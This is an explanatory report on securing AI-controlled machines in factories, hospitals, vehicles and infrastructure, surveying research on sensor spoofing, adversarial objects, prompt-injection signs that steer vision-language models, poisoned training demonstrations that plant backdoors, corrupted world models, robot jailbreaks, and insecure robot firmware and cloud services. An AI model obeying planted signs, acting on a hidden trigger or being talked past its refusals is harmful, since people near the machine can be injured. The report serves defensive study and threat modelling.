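# Security standards for physical AI in factories, hospitals, vehicles and infrastructure

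## What physical AI is and how its security differs from that of software

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses its surroundings and acts on them through actuators such as motors, brakes, pumps and valves, which turn commands into movement. Examples include driverless cars, factory arms that sort unfamiliar parts, and delivery robots that find their own way through a building. Securing such a machine means preventing people from taking it over, tampering with it or deceiving it. This draws on both computer security and the engineering of safe machinery, two professions that developed separately and whose rules sometimes conflict.

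Physical AI is a new term with no agreed definition. *Physical AI*, by Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026), defines it as systems that "perceive, model, and act upon the physical world through continuous feedback". *피지컬 AI의 현황과 시사점*, by 이, 유 and 안 for South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, compares definitions from universities, research bodies and companies, and settles on AI inside a physical body that perceives through sensors, decides for itself and acts. Both definitions require a closed loop between sensing and acting, which excludes a chatbot that advises a plant engineer and a welding arm that repeats a programmed path.

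Some machines are borderline cases of physical AI. An automated guided vehicle, as 이 and colleagues describe it, follows a magnetic strip or a row of QR codes, while an autonomous mobile robot maps the building and plans its own route. The mobile robot clearly qualifies, but the guided vehicle is harder to classify because newer models use some AI to avoid collisions. Many researchers use "embodied AI" to mean much the same thing as physical AI, although Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that embodied AI can also be studied in simulation, where it can't injure anyone.

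### The loop and what surrounds it

A hypothetical hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. Its sensors are cameras, wheel encoders and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A perception model, usually a trained neural network, turns their readings into a description of the scene, such as a corridor with a parked bed and a person walking to the left. A planner then picks the next move, such as waiting or going round the bed. In some newer robots, a single vision-language-action model does both jobs, turning camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. A controller converts the chosen move into wheel speeds, and the actuators turn the wheels or unlock the medicine drawer. The sensors then take new readings, and the cycle repeats.

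The robots also rely on computers outside this loop. A fleet manager, typically a server in the hospital, assigns deliveries and calls the lifts. The manufacturer's cloud service stores maps and logs and retrains the models, and an update channel delivers new software and models to the robots. Feng and colleagues put the cloud, the fleet data and the updates in the top layer of a four-layer architecture. The algorithms are in the second layer, the operating system and the middleware (the software that passes messages between components) are in the third, and the hardware is at the bottom. Attacking the top layer takes the least effort per robot, because one malicious update can reach every robot the manufacturer has sold.

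The same loop appears in all four sectors.

| Sector | Machine | Senses | Moves | A wrong movement can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Arm that picks mixed parts from a bin | Camera images, grip force | Joints, gripper | Crush a worker's hand |
| Hospital | Medicine robot | Camera images, distances, wheel position | Wheels, drawer lock | Knock over a patient or release the wrong drug |
| Vehicles | Driverless taxi | Camera images, lidar, radar, satellite position | Steering, brakes, motor | Run into a pedestrian |
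| Infrastructure | Waterworks controller with a learned model of demand | Pressure, level, flow | Pumps, valves | Flood a street or cut off a district |

### What changes when the output is movement

Physical AI can injure people, and an injury cannot be reversed like a fraudulent bank transfer or restored from a backup like an office's files. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and the planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. The operator later paid a settlement of several million dollars. The incident was not an attack, but an attacker able to cause the same misclassification could cause the same injury.

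Physical AI also leaves little time for security checks. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 2.8 metres during a check that takes a tenth of a second. *피지컬AI도 보안 비상…상용 로봇 3종서 38개 취약점 발견* (김, 2026) reports a warning from a research head at ETRI, a South Korean electronics research institute, that slow security processing can delay control of the machine. Human approval is even slower, so an engineer can approve a maintenance schedule but not a braking command. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, covers AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical processes. It recommends keeping a human in the loop, but also warns that where AI directly influences control, problems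 can escalate before operators notice them.

Physical AI also differs from other software in what counts as input. A web application receives data through forms and interfaces that its developers defined, while the medicine robot's cameras take in whatever is in the corridor, including posters, reflections on a wet floor and the print on a visitor's shirt. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the environment becomes the attack surface. An altered object in the room bypasses digital defences such as firewalls, and the same attack can keep working against different models and even after a software update.

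Attackers can also gain physical access to the machine. Cloud software runs in locked, guarded data centres, whereas a robot may stand unattended in a corridor. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) ranks attackers by the access they need, from those who only choose inputs and watch outputs to those who open up the chips in a laboratory. Someone who has captured a device can read its storage, use its debug ports and measure its power consumption, but does not automatically gain control of the processor's isolated, trusted part. The larger worry is often the rest of the fleet, because stealing one robot exposes every other robot that shares its secret key.

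The safe state for a machine depends on where it is and what it is doing, so a designer who writes only "stop on error" has not specified one. Switching off is the standard emergency measure for an office computer under attack, but it can endanger a patient on a ventilator or the people in a car in the middle lane of a motorway. Even the medicine robot does harm if it halts across the doorway of a resuscitation room. In the San Francisco case, the harmful action was pulling over, which is normally cautious.

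Finally, these machines stay in service for longer than office equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives office equipment a life of three to five years and OT 10 to 15 years or sometimes longer. A robot bought in 2026 may still be in use in 2040, perhaps on an operating system that its vendor no longer patches. Even when a patch exists, installing it is slow because the vendor and the user both have to test it, the owner may have to plan the outage weeks ahead, and some systems need revalidation afterwards. Approval covers only the version that the assessors examined, so the owner of a surgical robot can have to choose between keeping a version with a known vulnerability and installing a patched one that hasn't been approved.

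These differences change the usual ranking of security goals. Security engineers work with three: confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody has altered the data) and availability (the system works when needed). According to NIST, data confidentiality and integrity matter most in office IT, where a short outage is not a major risk. In operational technology (OT), human safety comes first, followed by protection of the process, and even a brief outage may be unacceptable.

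The relative importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability depends on what the machine does, so the common summary that physical AI reverses software's order of priorities is too simple. If a hospital's medicine robot breaks down, a nurse can walk to the pharmacy, but if someone has altered its delivery list, a patient may get another patient's drug. Integrity therefore matters more than availability for the robot. Availability matters far more for a ventilator. Confidentiality still matters too. CISA notes that a central store of operational data can help an attacker plan a more precise physical effect, so a data leak may lead to an injury later.

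### Safety and security

Functional safety aims to keep people unharmed when equipment fails by accident, while security deals with people who cause failures on purpose. Suppose a robot has two sensors, each of which misses a person once in a thousand encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in a million encounters, and a safety engineer can reasonably rely on that figure. But the figure no longer holds if an attacker uses a light source to blind both sensors at once, because the misses are then not independent.

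Attacks and accidents often have the same consequences, however. Feng and colleagues give the example of a lidar failing to detect an obstacle, which either a hostile laser pulse or a chance reflection can cause. The person in the robot's path is equally at risk in both cases. Security for physical AI must therefore protect people as well as information.

Physical AI security also requires more than verifying who sent a message. ROS 2, a common middleware for robots, has a security extension with certificates, signed permissions and encryption. A second survey titled *Physical AI* (2026) notes that these mechanisms verify a message's origin and integrity and the sender's permissions, but not whether the message is fresh, correct or safe. If false input causes a robot's planner to send a command that drives the robot into a patient, the command is still authentic and passes all these checks.

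Safety and security can also conflict. For security, a hospital's drug store should stay locked when the power fails, but in a fire its door must open. NIST puts safety first: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." By that rule, an emergency stop should not require a password. But if anyone can press the stop button, any visitor can halt the robot, and if a door unlocks on a fire alarm, a thief can open it by setting off the alarm. Good design can sometimes remove the conflict, for instance with a door that always opens from the inside but stays locked from the outside. Where it cannot, somebody has to decide which risk to accept and record the reason.

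### Laws, standards, guides and certificates

Anyone who has to show that a machine is secure will deal with laws, standards, guides and certificates, which differ in how binding they are. A law is binding, and breaking it can lead to a fine or a ban on sales. Many countries, for example, forbid a manufacturer to sell a car model before an authority has approved the design. A standard is a set of technical requirements that experts have agreed in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, contract or insurer requires it. A guide gives advice and has no formal pass or fail. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a particular product or organisation met particular requirements when it was examined, so it does not cover later changes to the software.

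NIST's and CISA's publications on OT are guides, and so are the "security models" of KISA, South Korea's internet security agency, which are reference documents that each cover one industry. 방 (2026), in *KISA "피지컬AI 보안모델 곧 선봬...AI기반 SECaaS 내년 시행"*, reported that KISA had finished eight of these models, including ones for smart factories, digital healthcare and robots, and would release one for physical AI at the end of December 2026. A company that follows such a model may well build a better machine, but it does not receive a certificate for doing so.

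Some documents described as AI standards set no requirements. CISA lists three "top AI technical standards" from the European body ETSI. One of them, TS 104 223, sets baseline requirements, but another, TR 104 128, is titled a guide, and the letters TR stand for technical report. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, on functional safety and AI, is also a technical report. It provides information rather than requirements, so a buyer learns very little from a supplier's claim of "compliance" with it.

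Existing standards do not fully cover physical AI. According to CISA, current international AI standards mostly fit AI in office IT, and AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial settings. The ETRI research head whom 김 quoted similarly said that robot safety standards and general AI risk frameworks each define only part of what physical AI needs. For now, buyers have to combine the two.

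### How much of this is new

Less of physical AI security is new than the term suggests. Engineers who protect power stations and assembly lines were dealing with bodily harm, tight timing, processes that cannot simply stop and equipment that outlives its software long before anyone used neural networks to control machinery. NIST's guide covers all of these problems. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists the spoofing of sensors and actuators among the field's historical concerns, along with network attacks and insiders. Ordinary equipment also remains a target. 박 (2026), in *[보안긴급진단]〈2〉산업시설 해킹, 정보 유출 넘어 안전 위협*, described cyberattacks on refrigeration equipment at a large French supermarket and at grocery stores on US military bases, with similar damage in seven European countries.

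Yang and colleagues sorted 24 elements of AI governance by how well they apply to AI that has a physical body. Two carry over unchanged, 17 need reformulating, and five have no counterpart in digital AI, including physical safety and cyber-physical security. Physical safety and cyber-physical security are new to people who have worked only on chatbots, but plant engineers already deal with both routinely and are instead new to working with AI models.

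Ma and colleagues defend a stronger claim. In their view many failures of embodied AI are neither flaws of language models nor classic control-system flaws, but arise from the way the parts fit together. They give four reasons:

- An instruction can make sense in words and still be dangerous in practice, because language leaves out force, friction and timing.
- The same action can be harmless in one physical state and harmful in another.
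- Small errors grow as they pass round the loop.
- Steps that are each safe can add up to an unsafe course.

Only the first of these looks new. Control engineers have long known that physical systems respond unevenly and that feedback can amplify errors, and safety engineers have long studied accidents in which no single part failed. Ma and colleagues note that in traditional systems engineers could often enforce safety at the control layer, because behaviour followed predefined logic. This works less well when a planner keeps revising its own goals and sequences of actions, because safety violations are harder to foresee and contain.

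A learned component brings three difficulties that the older discipline did not face in this form. The first is the lack of a complete specification. An engineer can write down when a tank valve must close and test the program against that rule, but nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that shows a person, including a person under a blanket on a trolley. Developers use training examples in place of the specification, and these are always incomplete.

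Retraining a model is also harder to check than repairing ordinary control code. A programmer can point to the changed lines of code and argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout the network, so a model that has learned to recognise wheelchairs may now respond differently to drip stands. Even without retraining, a model can become less accurate through what CISA calls drift, when the data it receives no longer resemble its training data, as might happen when a hospital buys new beds.

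The third concerns inputs that an adversary has chosen. A perception model that finds 999 out of 1,000 people in a test has a failure rate of 0.1 per cent on scenes like those in the test. An attacker, however, can choose the scene. If he finds a pattern that hides a person and can reproduce it, the model may miss nearly everyone who stands behind it, and the test score does not reflect that risk.

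Because of these difficulties, CISA advises that large language models should almost certainly not be used to make safety decisions in OT, and that any process involving AI should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. A waterworks can usually do this because its old controller is still in place. Falling back is harder for a driverless taxi, which relies on learned perception to detect pedestrians and may have nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

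## How AI-controlled machines are attacked

An attacker can make a machine move harmfully by misleading its AI model or by bypassing it. A false sensor reading, a printed sign or a doctored training example can lead the model to choose the wrong movement. An attacker who takes over a wireless link, an account or an update channel can command the machine directly. Researchers have done both to real robots, although much of the work on misleading models has used only simulations.

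### False signals and deceptive objects

Sensor spoofing exploits the way a sensor measures. A lidar measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses, so a well-timed pulse from another laser can make it detect an obstacle that isn't there. Counterfeit satellite signals can similarly make a receiver calculate the wrong position. Both sensors are working as designed, so a self-test for broken hardware finds no fault. A false obstacle can delay a hospital robot delivering medicine, and a false gap where a patient is standing can cause the robot to hit the patient.

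Adversarial objects exploit the perception model. The attacker tests shapes or surface patterns on that model or a similar one and keeps those that push its output towards the wrong answer. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which dirty patterns on a road misled lane detection and 3D-printed objects deceived the perception of autonomous vehicles. It also notes that attacks based on slight alterations to an image often fail in real surroundings because noise and changing conditions mask the alterations.

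An intruder who is already inside the robot's computer can alter the images after the camera has captured them. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested this on simulated robot arms. The attack changed each pixel only slightly, so that the picture still looked normal, and searched for new changes each time the robot replanned. The search used only the model's outputs. On one model, the share of tasks completed fell from 96.5 to 43.1 per cent. Alterations developed on one variant of the model also worked on others, and their effect came within 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points of that of attacks tailored to those variants.

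Li and his co-authors do not claim that a printed pattern would have the same effect. Someone who controls the camera feed may have simpler ways to cause harm, so the experiment is better evidence that the model is fragile than that such an attack is likely. An attacker would choose this method mainly to avoid detection, since a robot that drops things looks faulty rather than hacked.

### Signs that give orders

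Vision-language models can read text in a scene, but they do not reliably distinguish it from instructions. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where the model will read it as data and then act on it as a command. The attacker does not have to touch the robot or connect to its network. In a hospital, a poster beside the lift could be enough. Speech from a loudspeaker could have the same effect on a robot that takes spoken instructions.

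Burbano and colleagues designed such signs for a drone looking for a landing place, a drone tracking a car, a driving system and a small robotic vehicle. Their software searched for effective wording, colours, sizes and positions. Each sign had to work across many views of a scene, because an attacker cannot know which frame the camera will capture. They assumed that the attacker knows the robot's task and standing instructions and can query the model, but cannot see inside it. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5. On photographs not used in the search, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer in 71 per cent of landing scenes, 82 per cent of driving scenes and 91 per cent of tracking scenes.

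They then printed the signs and tested them in the physical world. Another vehicle stood in front of the robotic vehicle, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to proceed for 4.28 per cent of the images from the robot's camera. That rose to 87.76 per cent with a sign on the obstructing vehicle and 92.50 per cent with a sign beside it. InternVL's error rate rose from 17.40 per cent without a sign to 54.29 per cent with one on the vehicle and 42.14 per cent with one beside it. In a separate flight simulation, the drone always chose a clear roof over one strewn with debris. When a sign labelled the dangerous roof as safe, the drone went there in 92 per cent of runs.

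GPT-4o's explanations included the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but gave the sign as a reason to go ahead. The failure was therefore in the model's decision rather than its perception.

A casually written sign would work much less often. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time, against 72.75 per cent when the software had also optimised the sign's appearance. A well-designed sign with poorly chosen words succeeded only 6.3 per cent of the time. Both models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones. However, better models are not automatically safer, since Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater susceptibility on unfamiliar scenes to its better reading ability. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby may not understand what the robot has read.

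### Poisoned demonstrations

A vision-language-action model learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot carrying out a task correctly. An attacker who can add doctored demonstrations to the training data can plant a backdoor. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, then does what the attacker taught it. A buyer's acceptance test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger.

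Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, planted backdoors in four such models by poisoning only 1 per cent of the training demonstrations. The attack was meant to make the robot complete a whole task of the attacker's choosing, which is harder than making it fail because the arm has to approach, grasp, carry and put down the wrong object. In their best-known result, from a simulation, the model carried out the attacker's task in 86.4 per cent of trials with the trigger present. Without the trigger, it completed its normal tasks 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 97.6 per cent for an unpoisoned model. The attack's average success rate across the four models and four sets of tasks was 78.2 per cent. Trials on a real robot also produced the hijacked movements.

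The attack is harder than the 1 per cent poisoning rate suggests, because the attacker has to run the training, not just contribute a few recordings. The method trains separate sets of weights on clean and poisoned examples, then merges them. Two earlier attacks, which mixed all the examples as usual, had average success rates of no more than 16 per cent at the same rate of poisoning. A dishonest or hacked supplier of models is therefore a bigger worry than one dishonest contributor of data.

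Backdoor triggers can be ordinary. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor activated by an object combined with a phrase in the instruction. On a physical robot, the object was a blue cube. *State Backdoor* (2026) instead uses the arm's starting position as the trigger, so checking the robot's surroundings for suspicious objects would not reveal it. The paper reports success rates above 90 per cent in experiments with five models and five real-world tasks.

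### False predictions

Some newer robots and driving systems contain a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change if the machine takes a given action. A planner can use the predictions to compare actions, and a safety check can reject an action whose predicted outcome looks dangerous, but the check is reliable only if the prediction is accurate. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for a confident but wrong prediction that makes an unsafe action look safe.

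Attackers can corrupt a world model during training or while it is running. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes a backdoor planted during training in a model that predicts what a car's front camera will see next. When the trigger is present, the route planner acts on a false prediction. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) manipulates two inputs to a running model, the detailed road map and the boxes that mark where objects are. This attack succeeded up to 55 per cent of the time when the attacker had full access to the model. Both attacks were tested in experiments on driving models, not on cars in traffic.

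A safety check can fail in two opposite ways. The second attack in *BadWAM* changed the robot's movements while keeping its predicted future close to normal, so a monitor that checked only the prediction could approve a movement that did not match it. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) describes the reverse, an attack that badly corrupts the prediction a safety check relies on but hardly changes the robot's ordinary performance. A hospital that judged its robots by completed deliveries would not notice that the check had stopped working.

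Liu and colleagues add that the damage can spread. Developers use world models to generate artificial training data, so one poisoned model could contaminate many others that were never exposed to the original poison. A robot may also store the result of an attack as legitimate experience and learn from it. The survey bases both claims on how such systems work and gives no measurements of how often either happens.

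### Harmful instructions

An attacker can also ask the robot to do something harmful. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and a jailbreak is wording that gets past the refusal. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a standard test for jailbreaks of robots and vehicles. Its 18 categories of harm come from two industrial robot safety standards (ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066), Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and reports of accidents. The grouping in the left column below was added for ease of reading.

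| Group | The 18 categories |
|---|---|
| Injury and damage | Collision with people; collision with robots; collision with objects; excessive force or pressure; unsafe motion; entrapment or crushing |
| Privacy | Unauthorised capture; misuse of data; unauthorised sharing; unauthorised retention |
| Treatment of people | Discrimination; deception or manipulation; pornography; hateful conduct |
| Crime and public order | Public disruption; terrorism or weaponisation; theft; trespassing |

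Lists of harms for chatbots don't need to include crushing or excessive force. The categories for robots also cover harm done without hitting anyone. For example, the medicine robot could film a patient undressing or refuse to serve a patient.

The test uses 590 images of places where a robot or car might work. Each image comes with one harmful and one harmless instruction that suit the scene, such as handing over an object with excessive force or with a gentle grip. The model has to answer "okay" or "deny" to each instruction. Its security rate (S) is the share of harmful instructions it refuses, averaged over the attacks, and its utility rate (U) is the share of harmless ones it accepts. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, 2SU/(S + U), so a model that refuses every instruction scores zero despite its perfect security rate.

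Without any attack, the models differed in how well they balanced refusing harmful instructions with accepting harmless ones. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the largest share of harmful instructions, 98.28 per cent, but accepted only 94.91 per cent of harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Nano had the best combined score, refusing 96.24 per cent of harmful instructions and accepting 99.49 per cent of harmless ones. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the only one of the five models made specifically for robots, refused the smallest share of harmful instructions, 88.39 per cent.

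Yeke and colleagues tried four jailbreaks on the Gemini robotics model. The most effective, "conceptual deception", words a harmful request so that the harm is less obvious. It succeeded 94 to 99 per cent of the time on four of the six image sets, but only 37 and 29 per cent on the other two. A supplier's single figure for resistance to jailbreaks therefore means little unless the buyer knows which images were in the test.

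Two defences helped in some tests but not in others. RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans against rules, cut the success rate of one jailbreak from 81 to 31 per cent on the image set built around the 18 categories, but did not lower the 94 per cent success rate of another, conceptual deception. A safety prompt from Google raised the security rate from 81 to 95 per cent on one set but lowered it from 57.5 to 54.5 per cent on the driving images. The defences caused little of the expected loss of usefulness. With RoboGuard, the model accepted every harmless instruction in all six sets. With Google's prompt, acceptance fell only once, from 93 to 90 per cent, which was within the margin of error.

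That result may make the defences look better than they are, because a model can say "okay" without doing the job. RoboGuard also sometimes dropped words that signalled danger, such as "violently", when it translated an instruction into a plan. All the instructions in these tests were in English, and each scene was a still picture. No robot moved, so the attack rates measure how often the model agrees to do harm. A real robot might still be unable to do it, for instance because of a separate limit on speed or force.

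### Routes around the AI

An attacker who can send commands directly to a robot does not need to deceive its AI model. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that universities, inspection teams and hobbyists use. They intercepted its wireless traffic, reverse-engineered its phone app, and tested its cloud service and hardware, finding ten flaws that they call the "Ten Sins".

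| Part of the system | Flaws | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless set-up | One encryption key shared by all robots; predictable greeting between app and robot; exposed Wi-Fi password | Pose as the owner's app and join the robot's network |
| Network connections | App accepts any server's certificate; fixed default password for remote login | Read and alter traffic, or take over the operating system |
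| AI module | Refusals that work in English but not in Chinese | Obtain abusive or unsafe dialogue |
| Phone app | Internal command relay open to other apps on the phone | Send forged movement commands |
| Cloud account | Weak proof of ownership when adding a robot; weak proof when removing one | Claim someone else's robot or lock out its owner |
| Debug port | No protection for the robot's firmware | Copy the firmware or install an altered version |

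The app for the Go2 robot encrypts the messages that connect a new robot to Wi-Fi, but every copy of the app contains the same key, so anyone who extracts it can decrypt the set-up traffic of any Go2. The set-up also supplies values for the channel that later carries movement commands, so a weakness in the set-up can lead to control of the robot's movements.

An attacker needs a cable to use the debug port and must be nearby to exploit the wireless set-up, but can use the login password from any device on the same local network. Only one of the ten flaws, the Chinese-language gap, concerns the AI. Huang, Li and their co-authors argue that it could lead to unsafe movement in robots controlled by conversation, but they demonstrated only role-play and insults.

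Robots from other makers have similar problems. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI hacking tool on three consumer robots and found 38 vulnerabilities. The figure in the ETRI talk that 김 reported comes from this paper. Given only each product's name, the tool looked for connections, tested them and wrote working attacks where it could. A human operator guided it and stepped in when a test reached the makers' cloud systems.

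The lawnmower had nine vulnerabilities. A debugging service left open on the local network gave full control of its computer without a password, and the computer held login details shared by the whole fleet. Those details led to the maker's message server, which still had its default administrator password. From that server, the researchers could see 267 connected robots and confirmed they could send commands to any of them.

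Researchers found 12 flaws in a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk. It accepted Bluetooth connections without authentication, and some of its commands control the motors. An attacker might therefore be able to injure or unbalance a wearer, but the researchers did not demonstrate this. They identified two of the flaws only by reading the app's code, and they did not confirm one of their more alarming findings, a number error that might reverse a motor setting.

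The window cleaner had 17 flaws. The researchers ran 16 commands on it, including motor control, without authentication, and it accepted firmware data without checking a signature. They conclude that someone within Bluetooth range could switch off the suction while the robot was clinging to a window. A further flaw, a leak from another company's product in the shared cloud service, appeared only once.

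Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the tool worked for about seven hours in total and estimate that experts would have needed 33. The comparison is rough, and most of the team has a commercial interest in it because they work for Alias Robotics, which develops the hacking tool and sells protection for robots. They claim that such discoveries used to take months of specialised research, but a separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. A safer conclusion is that these robots were easy for both people and AI to break into.

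The flaws were harder to fix than to find. The researchers tried to report them to all three manufacturers, and the exoskeleton's maker replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports. An owner who knows about the flaws then has no patch to install on a machine worn on someone's legs.

Attackers can also target robot middleware such as ROS 2, whose security extension offers no protection if they steal its keys. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of concept in which Sakib and colleagues compromised the control of an autonomous vehicle platform by tampering with its software supply chain and extracting the stored keys. The resulting commands would have looked legitimate to every other component. A malicious update from a hijacked update service would look legitimate too.

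### Where the main danger lies

Researchers disagree about which of these routes matters most. Huang, Li and colleagues conclude that the dominant risks come from the infrastructure around the model. Nine of the ten flaws they describe are there, and several let an attacker control the robot regardless of what the model would refuse. The three consumer robots support this view, since each lacked basic authentication somewhere in its control path. The ETRI researcher in 김's report named the same weaknesses in today's robots: connections without authentication, exposed login details and passwords written into the software.

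However, a count of flaws partly reflects where the testers looked. The Go2 team tested the AI module only with prompts in different languages. Specialists in backdoors or adversarial objects might have found a different number of flaws.

The model could be considered the main danger because good conventional security does not stop these attacks. Even if the medicine robot had a unique key, an encrypted connection and signed updates, its camera would still capture the poster by the lift. A model file can contain a backdoor even when the supplier has correctly signed it. However, most of the evidence comes from simulations, photographs and laboratory robots. It shows that the models are vulnerable, but is much weaker evidence of how often attackers will target them while there are easier ways to attack the machines.

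Ma and colleagues consider both explanations insufficient and blame mismatches between the parts of the system, for the four reasons given in the previous section. They sort attacks by the assumption each one breaks: that the robot's goals match the user's, that its vision and language agree, or that its surroundings are what they appear to be. They also observe that the parts rarely pass on how uncertain their outputs are. A perception model that detects a free path with very low confidence passes on only "free path", and the robot drives ahead at full speed when it should slow down and look again.

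Two of the experiments described earlier fit this explanation well. GPT-4o's answers mentioned the collision risk but still told the vehicle to proceed, and the model in *BadWAM* could predict one future while choosing movements that led to another. Neither case is simply a failure of perception. The survey is weaker evidence, because a classification of published attacks cannot be used to estimate what proportion of real failures come from mismatches. The theory also doesn't explain security weaknesses such as default passwords.

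The Go2 study and the survey conflict less than they seem to, and four researchers, including Boyang Ma, co-wrote both. The Go2 study identifies flaws for a manufacturer to fix in robots now on sale, and the survey explains why fixing them will not be enough. Which danger is greater depends on the machine. An attacker doesn't need an optimised sign to control a window cleaner that accepts commands from any phone within range, but for a driverless taxi with well-protected connections, the easiest attack may be through what it sees on the street.

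### Attacks on physical equipment in 2026

In October 2026, attackers remotely switched on the defrost function of refrigeration units in hundreds of French supermarkets. It was the year's most visible attack on physical equipment, and it did not need AI. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites a French broadcaster's count of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. The broadcaster identified the targets as controllers from the Danish company Danfoss that were running older software. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Fires started, food spoiled after hackers heat supermarket fridges in France*, Intermarché's owner said that refrigerators in around 150 stores had heated to 50 degrees Celsius for six hours. The two counts may cover different degrees of damage.

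These were ordinary controllers with no learned model to deceive, and the attackers misused a function that every such unit needs. *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026) reported that at least two supermarkets with devices from Dixell, a different supplier from Danfoss, were also disrupted.

Attackers can stop physical work without reaching a controller. In his ETNews article on the refrigeration attacks, 박 also cites two cases from September 2025. Ransomware disabled the ordering and shipping systems of the Japanese brewer Asahi and disrupted its production, and a cyberattack halted car production at Jaguar Land Rover. South Korean manufacturers reported 364 security incidents to KISA in 2025, up from 333 in 2024, and 191 in the first half of 2026, up 21.7 per cent from a year earlier.

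In August, US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens S7 industrial controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). Energy, water and agricultural businesses use such controllers to run pumps and monitor processes. The agencies called the threat active and said it could lead to accidents and equipment damage, but the activity they described was reconnaissance and the development of attack tools.

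On 5 December, the FBI warned of attacks on a wider range of targets. It said attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI published 102 internet addresses and technical traces of a tool called ARTEX to help organisations recognise the attacks. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) describes a danger of break-ins and theft of sensitive data, not of physical damage.

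The attackers in the Siemens campaign and in the campaigns the FBI warned about used tools that involved AI. None of the 2026 incidents described here is known to have exploited an AI model in the target. An attacker can still use AI to find a way into a waterworks that has no AI of its own.

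## Building a threat model for one machine

A threat model is a written account of what must be protected, from whom, through which entry points and with what consequences. The team uses it to identify which attacks from the previous section matter for a given machine, because many hardly do and nobody can defend equally against them all. To build the model, the team draws the system, lists the harms to prevent and the entry points, describes the attackers, traces their paths to each harm, rates those paths and decides which to treat. Teams that start from attacks instead of harms tend to protect against the attacks they already know.

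The example here is the hospital medicine robot, with invented settings and ratings. A vision-language model plans its movements and can read signs. A setting in the navigation software limits its speed to 1 metre per second. A separate laser scanner, which uses no AI, triggers an emergency stop when anything comes within 0.8 metres. The medicine drawer opens only for a nurse's badge. A fleet manager on a hospital server sends routes and settings to a dozen robots, and the manufacturer can log in to that server for maintenance.

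### Drawing the system

The usual drawing is a data flow diagram, in which boxes represent people, programs and data stores, and arrows represent the data that pass between them. The team then draws trust boundaries around the parts it controls. Every arrow that crosses a boundary needs attention, because something inside is accepting data from outside.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) presents such a diagram for a wheeled robot that plans with help from a large language model in the cloud. One boundary surrounds the robot and another surrounds the local server that runs it. Data cross these boundaries at six places: the user's interface, the cloud model, an external camera, outside data services, the wireless link to the robot, and the robot's contact with its surroundings. Network attacks, adversarial inputs and prompt injection often appeared at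 the same crossing. The wireless link, for example, carries both commands that an intruder could forge and camera data that may show a deceptive sign.

The medicine robot has similar crossings.

| Crossing | What passes | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ward tablet to fleet manager | Delivery requests | A stolen login sends a drug to the wrong ward |
| Manufacturer to fleet manager | Updates, maintenance commands | A hijacked account changes every robot |
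| Lift system to fleet manager | Lift positions, door states | False reports strand the robots |
| Fleet manager to robot | Routes, settings | A forged setting raises the speed limit |
| Service port to robot | Diagnostics, software | A contractor copies the robot's keys |
| Corridor to sensors | Light, reflections, speech | A poster gives the robot an order |

Most bad diagrams are incomplete because engineers draw the connections they designed and forget the service port that the factory left on. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, ask for three facts about every control unit in a vehicle: which secret keys it holds and whether other units share them, where it decides whether to accept an update or a service login, and which debug ports still work in the production version. Somebody has to check the ports on a real unit, because design documents record only what the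 designers intended.

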